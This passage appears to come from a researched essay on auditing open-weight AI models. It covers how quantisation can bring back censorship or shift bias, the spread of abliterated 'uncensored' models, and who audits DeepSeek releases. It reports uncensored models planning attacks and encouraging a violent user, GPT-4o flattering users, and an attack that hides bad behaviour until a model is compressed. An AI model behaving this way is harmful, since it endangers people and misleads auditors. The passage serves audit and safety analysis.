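Copies of the same model can differ in what they refuse to discuss. Perplexity tried to remove Chinese censorship in R1-1776-70B, but Rager and colleagues found censorship in a compressed copy that stored its weights at 8 bits. That copy refused ten groups of topics, none of which the 16-bit copy refused. When the researchers asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit copy left its reasoning blank and declined to answer, as R1 might have done, while the 16-bit copy reasoned about the protests and described them.

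They saw similar censorship in Perplexity's service for developers. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the service ran the compressed version, although the company had evaluated the uncompressed one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Until the fix, its customers were using a model that still had some of the censorship the company said it had removed.

Rager and colleagues don't establish why compression had this effect. Perplexity's training may have made the model only slightly more likely to answer than to refuse, so that a small change to the weights was enough to reverse its behaviour. The result is weak evidence of how often censorship returns, because it comes from one model and one method of compression, and 8-bit copies usually stay close to the original. But it does show that an auditor can't safely assume censorship won't return when a model is compressed.

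### Answers that change while the average stays the same

The evidence on social bias comes from many more models. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten open models of 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters with 50 compressed copies of them. The 13 tests covered tasks from recognising stereotypes to continuing a biased passage.

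Up to 21 per cent of a model's answers switched between biased and unbiased after compression, even though its overall score didn't change significantly. Suppose a model gives 200 biased answers to 1,000 questions. If compression makes 100 of the biased answers unbiased and 100 of the others biased, the total is still 200, but a fifth of the answers have changed. The researchers always took the model's most probable answer, so the switches weren't due to random variation between attempts.

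Copies at 4 bits changed four to six times as much as copies at 8 bits. Uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. Larger models were not consistently more stable. The overall scores also did not show differences between social groups. Bias got worse by up to 18.6 per cent for some groups and improved by up to 14.1 per cent for others.

The figures for open-ended answers are less reliable than those for multiple-choice questions. Hua and colleagues used a safety classifier to decide which of these open answers were biased, and they report that its positive results were often wrong on two of the four open-ended tests.

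Other studies find a somewhat larger shift towards bias. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports slightly more stereotypes in open-ended tasks, especially after heavy compression, but also less toxic language. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, found that compression to 3 bits made 6 to 21 per cent of previously unbiased multiple-choice answers stereotypical. That figure excludes answers that changed in the other direction, so it isn't enough to show that the models became more biased overall.

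### Stereotypes that the usual checks miss

A model can pass the standard checks while giving stereotyped answers to everyday questions. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested this mainly on several copies of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, and less thoroughly on six other open models. The open-ended prompts, in eight languages, asked for ordinary advice. In one example from *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026), a landlord mentions that some of the tenants who are behind on rent are college students and some are middle-aged. The model could answer without generalising about either group.

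| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 bits | 5.2 bits | 2.8 bits | 1.1 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Unbiased answers to multiple-choice questions | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Open-ended answers with a stereotype, judged by Claude Sonnet 5 | Not tested | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Open-ended answers with a stereotype, judged by Qwen3-8B | Not tested | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |

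The refusal and multiple-choice results hardly changed, even after extreme compression. But Claude Sonnet 5 classified about a quarter of the open-ended answers as containing a stereotype. An organisation that relied only on the first two tests would have seen nothing wrong.

Ferrara did not run the open-ended test on the uncompressed model, which may produce the stereotypes just as often. The test therefore doesn't show that compression caused them, and it doesn't support his statement that compressed models reach users "measurably more biased".

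He is more cautious about whether bias increases with compression, calling that trend provisional because it depends on which model judges the answers. Bias rises steadily in Qwen3-8B's ratings but is roughly flat in Claude's. There is good reason to prefer Claude's ratings. On a separate set of 160 answers, Claude and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 85 per cent of the time, while Qwen3-8B's ratings did not correlate with either model's. An independent judge also reread the 48 answers from the 1.1-bit copy that Qwen3-8B had flagged, and found no biased content in ten.

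The results for the other models are inconclusive. For five of them, Ferrara compared copies labelled 8-bit with copies labelled 2-bit, and the differences were within the margin of error whichever judge he used. Claude rated only 60 answers from each copy, giving a margin of error of about ±11 percentage points, so the comparison could have missed a fairly large change.

The study's best evidence that compression matters comes from a second open-ended test with different prompts. The share of biased answers rose from 13.5 per cent in the 5.2-bit copy of Qwen3.6-27B to 23.0 per cent in the 2.8-bit copy according to an independent judge, and from 3.5 to 21.9 per cent according to Qwen3-8B. With about 960 answers from each copy, these increases are very unlikely to be due to chance. Compression to fewer than 3 bits may well increase bias, but this comparison does not cover compression from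 16 bits to 5, which is more common.

Letting the model reason before it answers roughly halved the rate of stereotypes in Qwen3.6-27B but made almost no difference in Google's Gemma-4-31B. Both results rely on Qwen3-8B's ratings, so they are tentative.

### Why some behaviour survives compression

Ferrara also proposes an explanation for why refusals hold up better than other behaviour. Let m be the margin by which a model favours an answer without a stereotype over one with a stereotype. Rounding the weights shifts this margin by a random amount, typically of size σ. The probability that the model switches to the stereotype is then

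P = Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. If σ is 1, a margin of 4 gives a probability of 0.003 per cent, while a margin of 0.5 gives 31 per cent. Storing each weight with one bit fewer doubles σ, which raises the two probabilities to 2.3 and 40 per cent.

The margins are probably wide for refusing harmful requests, because developers train models intensively to do so, but they may be narrow for avoiding stereotypes in advice to a landlord, which developers seldom train for specifically. Compression programs are unlikely to compensate, because they keep more bits for the weights that matter most on a sample of text, and Ferrara points out that people choose this text to preserve abilities such as coding, not fairness.

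Under the formula, rounding can also push a model that only slightly favours the stereotype towards the unbiased answer. This fits Hua and colleagues' finding that uncertain answers change in both directions. Compression can therefore alter many answers without making a model more biased on average. Ferrara acknowledges that his three measurements are too few to confirm the theory.

Apart from Rager and colleagues' comparison, these experiments concern stereotypes and other social bias. If the theory is right, compression should alter political slant just as easily. A model that is only slightly more likely to mention the arrests than to omit them in its account of the miners' strike could leave them out after compression and still refuse every harmful request in a standard test.

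### Identifying the copy

The bit count on a download's label is unreliable. Ferrara measured the files and found that the "4-bit" copy of Qwen3.6-27B averages 5.2 bits per weight and the "2-bit" copy 2.8, because the compression program keeps some parts at higher precision. The "4-bit" copy therefore needs 17.7 GB rather than the 13.5 GB its label implies. Both labels overstate the compression, although Ferrara wrote the opposite about labels in his article for a general audience. Two publishers can also keep different parts at higher precision, so their "4-bit" copies of the same model may behave differently.

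New versions of a model can appear quickly. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 and later a version labelled 0813, and NVIDIA published a compressed copy of that version on 27 August. CAISI's report on V4 Pro dates from May, so it doesn't directly cover either later release. For an earlier compressed copy, NVIDIA lists scores on five tests of ability, including 89.33 per cent on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 89.49 per cent for the 8-bit version. A programmer can find such scores reassuring, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the two copies describe Tiananmen Square in the same way.

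Egashira and colleagues, whom Ferrara cites, showed that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision but badly once a user compresses it. An auditor who tested only the 16-bit version would miss the bad behavior.

Auditors can prevent some of the confusion by publishing a checksum with their results. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A user whose download has the same checksum knows it is the file the auditor tested. If the checksums differ, the user can ask their copy some of the auditor's questions and compare the answers one by one, since the totals could match even if individual answers changed.

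Even identical files can give different results. Ferrara notes that the software that runs a model can calculate in 16-bit or 4-bit precision, whatever the precision of the file. The auditor should therefore also publish the software's name, version and settings. A user with a different set-up still has to rerun some of the questions.

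## What do people do with open weights, and who audits for everyone else?

The easiest way to change a model's values is to download a copy that someone else has changed. Many of these copies are on Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open weights, so researchers and journalists have tried to measure demand by counting them.

### Counting uncensored models

In May 2026 NPR counted over 6,000 abliterated models on the site, up from about 600 in 2024 (WXXI News, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*). The same month, the Financial Times published figures from Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, a free program that automates abliteration. According to a summary by the law firm Akerman, he said people had used Heretic to make over 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total.

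Such totals depend heavily on whether they include copies. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts models uncensored by any method between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies of them, so counting every upload would give more than three times the number of originals. GPT-5 did the sorting, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement.

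The growth looks real. Producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month until Heretic appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. 10a Labs attributes roughly 54 per cent of recent originals to Heretic, which would mean about 800 Heretic models by early March. That is far below Weidmann's figure for May, but he may have included compressed copies, or production may have kept accelerating.

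In September 2026, the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE, 2026), a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, put the number of abliterated models at "more than 5,000" and rising. That is lower than NPR's count from four months earlier, probably because NCITE and NPR searched in different ways.

### Why downloads don't count people

Hugging Face's public download totals combine downloads that reflect different amounts of use. One person may download three compressed versions of a model to see which runs best, and a server may fetch the same file every time it restarts. A hosting company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. The totals also have no history, so *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) had to record them daily to track changes.

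Average download counts are misleading because a few models get nearly all the downloads. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models with an average of 15,461 downloads each, but the tenth most downloaded had about 2.6 million. Popularity is also not evidence of quality. In *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics*, a hobbyist's comparison of altered copies of one Google model, the most downloaded copy was also the most damaged.

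Many people don't get their models from Hugging Face. Ollama, a popular program for running models on a personal computer, has its own library. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications built on uncensored models on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of these, 43 per cent mentioned Ollama in their instructions and 14 per cent mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face.

Download counts also don't show whether anyone audited a model, because the total rises by one whether someone asks the model a thousand test questions or deletes it after five minutes.

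### Local use and hosted use

A model on a laptop can work without an internet connection, and its developer receives no record of the conversations. But *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) argues that running a model locally does not by itself keep prompts confidential, because the surrounding software can expose or store them. NCITE's description of the prompts as untraceable by anyone, including the police, is therefore too strong. Prompts exposed through the software still don't give researchers a representative sample of what people ask.

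Outsiders can detect some self-hosted models because the owners have connected them to the public internet. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) found 320,102 such services. That count excludes models on computers that accept no outside connections, which is presumably how most people run models at home.

No published survey of the general public seems to have asked whether people run AI models locally. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) surveyed 2,015 American adults and defined an "AI service" as a consumer product such as ChatGPT or Claude. Someone who used only a copy of Qwen on a home computer would probably have answered that they didn't use an AI service.

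Hosted use leaves better records. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models from different companies. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of its tokens. The researchers work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service built for switching between models, so the share among all AI users could be very different. Aubakirova and colleagues also point out that the models people most often run themselves are small ones, so much of the use of small models doesn't pass through OpenRouter.

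People who want a model without refusals no longer need to download one. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers altered open models through a web browser. Its customers can't inspect the weights or confirm which copy they are using.

### Skills, values and entertainment

About 52 per cent of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter went to roleplay, a category that includes interactive fiction, games and adult content. Programming came second, with 15 to 20 per cent. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models are popular for roleplay partly because they have fewer content filters. This is plausible, but they saw only category labels, which software had assigned to about 0.25 per cent of prompts. They could not tell from these labels how many people chose an open model because a closed one had refused them. A few people with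 very long conversations could also account for many of the tokens.

*Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, found that members ran models at home because they wanted control, privacy and freedom from restrictions. One member needed to protect patients' privacy in therapy. Another calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest commercial service. Members also complained that open models were less capable than closed ones. The forum attracts enthusiasts, so these reasons may not be typical.

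There seem to be no data on what share of published fine-tunes aim to change a model's values rather than its skills. The large studies of Hugging Face classify models in other ways. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) divides downloads by the method used to make each model, such as fine-tuning or quantisation. *The ATOM Report* (2026) traces altered models to their originals through a tag that names the parent model. Neither study would distinguish a fine-tune for legal work from one for political balance.

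Many model cards wouldn't help researchers work out what a model is for. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models and found that as people fine-tune one model from another, the cards tend to get shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text.

The nearest available figure covers only the removal of restrictions. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 11,598 uncensored models in a collection of more than 700,000, or less than 2 per cent. That figure leaves out anyone who tried to make a model more even-handed, more religious or more sympathetic to trade unions.

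Of the applications 10a Labs found that were built with uncensored models, 37 per cent were general chatbots, 16 per cent were cybersecurity tools and another 16 per cent processed documents. The researchers classified a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. They had no category for harmless applications, so "ambiguous" could cover a program that summarises a novelist's violent drafts. None of the categories they report concerns political censorship.

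### The dispute over models that never refuse

Weidmann told NPR that he objects to the large AI companies, a "very small set of entities", deciding what a model may discuss. He compares AI to a search engine, which criminals can also use, and argues that existing power structures will become permanent if only the powerful have unrestricted models.

NCITE's researchers emphasise the harm such models could do. In April 2026 they let members of Congress question uncensored models. One congressman asked how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds (NCITE, 2026). At a second event in September, a congressional staffer had a chatbot plan a terrorist attack and then asked whether to go through with it, and the chatbot replied, "Yes, you should."

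These demonstrations show that the models will answer such questions, but not whether the answers were correct or would have taught an attacker more than a library could. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a benchmark that separates whether a model will help from how useful that help would be in practice. Evidence of actual misuse is mostly anecdotal. WXXI News mentions a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives.

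Samuel Hunter of NCITE worries less about the information abliterated models provide than about how cheerfully some of them encourage a user with a violent plan, especially a user with no other social contact. Weidmann's comparison with a search engine doesn't address this concern, because a search engine doesn't offer encouragement. The encouragement may well come from the original developer's post-training, which teaches models to be warm and helpful, and removing refusals would leave that tendency in place.

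The same limit weakens Weidmann's argument about power, because a model that no longer refuses requests may still give the answers its developer trained it to give.

The campaign group Tech Against Terrorism (2026) takes a position between these two. It found that many of the models it tested gave meaningful help with attacks, but it opposes a ban on open models and wants action where people distribute and evaluate them. Distribution is concentrated, since 10a Labs found that three accounts had made 52 per cent of the compressed copies. But Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep his tool available even if sites such as Hugging Face remove abliterated models.

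### Who audited DeepSeek's models

Most people who install a model will never audit it, just as most people who use an open-source web browser never read its code. Browser users still benefit from the few people who do. Zuckerberg's claim that open models "can be widely scrutinized" relies on this kind of division of labour.

DeepSeek should be a favourable case for the argument, because its models received enormous publicity and handled more tokens on OpenRouter than any other open family in the year to November 2025. The table lists some of the main findings on R1, released on 20 January 2025, and its close relatives.

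| Who reported | What they found or did | What they needed | Time after R1's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED | The app filtered answers, and the model was biased too | Chats with copies outside the app | Weeks |
| Perplexity | Trained a version that answers censored questions | The weights | About 1 month |
| Cyberey and Evans | Distilled models skipped their reasoning on sensitive subjects | Activations, for part of the work | About 3 months |
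| Naseh and colleagues | R1 gave stock answers far more often than refusals | Mostly the ability to send prompts | About 4 months |
| Rager and colleagues | A list of subjects that a related model refused | Control of how each reply begins | About 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek models repeated more Party talking points than American ones | The models' answers | About 8 months |
| CrowdStrike | R1 refused some politically sensitive coding tasks | Its own copy of R1 | About 10 months |

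Journalists, academics, companies and a government institute all agreed that the models censor Chinese politics. Perplexity and CrowdStrike had products to sell, and CAISI's announcement had a political purpose. Because their motives differed, the agreement between them and the academics is more convincing than any one of their reports.

Only Perplexity, along with Cyberey and Evans, had to alter a model or read its activations. The others worked from the models' outputs, though open weights helped some of them indirectly by letting organizations other than DeepSeek run the model, as CrowdStrike did.

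The obvious problem became public within weeks, but careful measurements took months, and by then DeepSeek was releasing newer models. It published an updated R1 in late May 2025, the same month that Naseh and colleagues and Rager and colleagues reported on the earlier generation. DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in April 2026, and CAISI's report on it in May 2026 didn't cover censorship. Someone choosing V4 Pro then would have had to rely largely on findings about its predecessors.

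The auditors also asked mainly about Chinese politics, because they expected to find censorship there. A trade unionist who wants to know how R1 describes strikes in Chile, or a teacher in Nigeria who wants to use it in history lessons, would learn very little from these reports.

Less famous models probably get much less attention. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts producing uncensored models, and most of those accounts had published only one. One student who repackages models has uploaded more than 26,000, too many for anyone to audit carefully.

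Auditors could still cover most downloads by concentrating on the most popular models. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* found that 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80 per cent of downloads. If each audit used $800 of computing time, as in the previous section's invented example, auditing all 249 would cost about $200,000. Many of them are probably not chatbots, which would lower the cost. Paying people who know each subject and language well enough to judge the answers would cost more than the computing.

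### Whether the findings reach the user

Someone who already suspects DeepSeek of censorship can quickly find several of these reports, but someone who wants a free model to summarise documents has no reason to search for them. That person is more likely to compare download counts, skim the model card and install whatever fits on their laptop. The developer or uploader writes that card and has little reason to mention an unflattering audit.

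Repackaging makes it harder for users to rely on other people's audits. An auditor may report a problem with the original model, while the user downloads a compressed copy from a different account under a slightly different name. People who use an application built on an open model may not know which model it contains. Even Perplexity tested one copy of R1 1776 for censorship and gave its customers another. Nobody seems to have measured how many users see an audit before choosing a model, or whether it changes their choice.

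### When users audit closed systems

People can also audit models without access to their weights. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, and people began posting conversations in which it praised terrible ideas and flattered users absurdly. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The following month, Grok's remarks about South Africa became public because people saw them in replies to unrelated questions.

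An earlier case was closer to a deliberate experiment. In 2020 Twitter users suspected that the site's automatic photo cropping favoured white faces over black ones. They posted pictures with one of each to see which the preview would show. The company later ran its own tests, found some bias and largely stopped cropping photos automatically.

Users were effective in these cases because so many of them used the same system and shared the results publicly. People who run open models at home have different copies, compression levels and system prompts, and most of their conversations stay private. If a hundred of them each see one strange answer about a strike, they may never learn that the others saw it too. In this respect, a popular closed chatbot can be easier for the public to audit than an open model.

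Open weights are more useful once somebody has noticed a problem, because a user can report the exact file and settings, and others can repeat the test years later. By contrast, after OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, outsiders could no longer test that version to find out what else had changed.

Repairs also reach people differently. OpenAI corrected GPT-4o for everyone at once, but users had to wait for the company to act. Anyone with the skill and hardware can try to repair an open model without permission, but the repair only reaches other people if they download the new copy. When Perplexity fixed its service, its customers got the correction automatically, while anyone running a faulty compressed copy on their own machine would have had to hear about the problem and replace the file.
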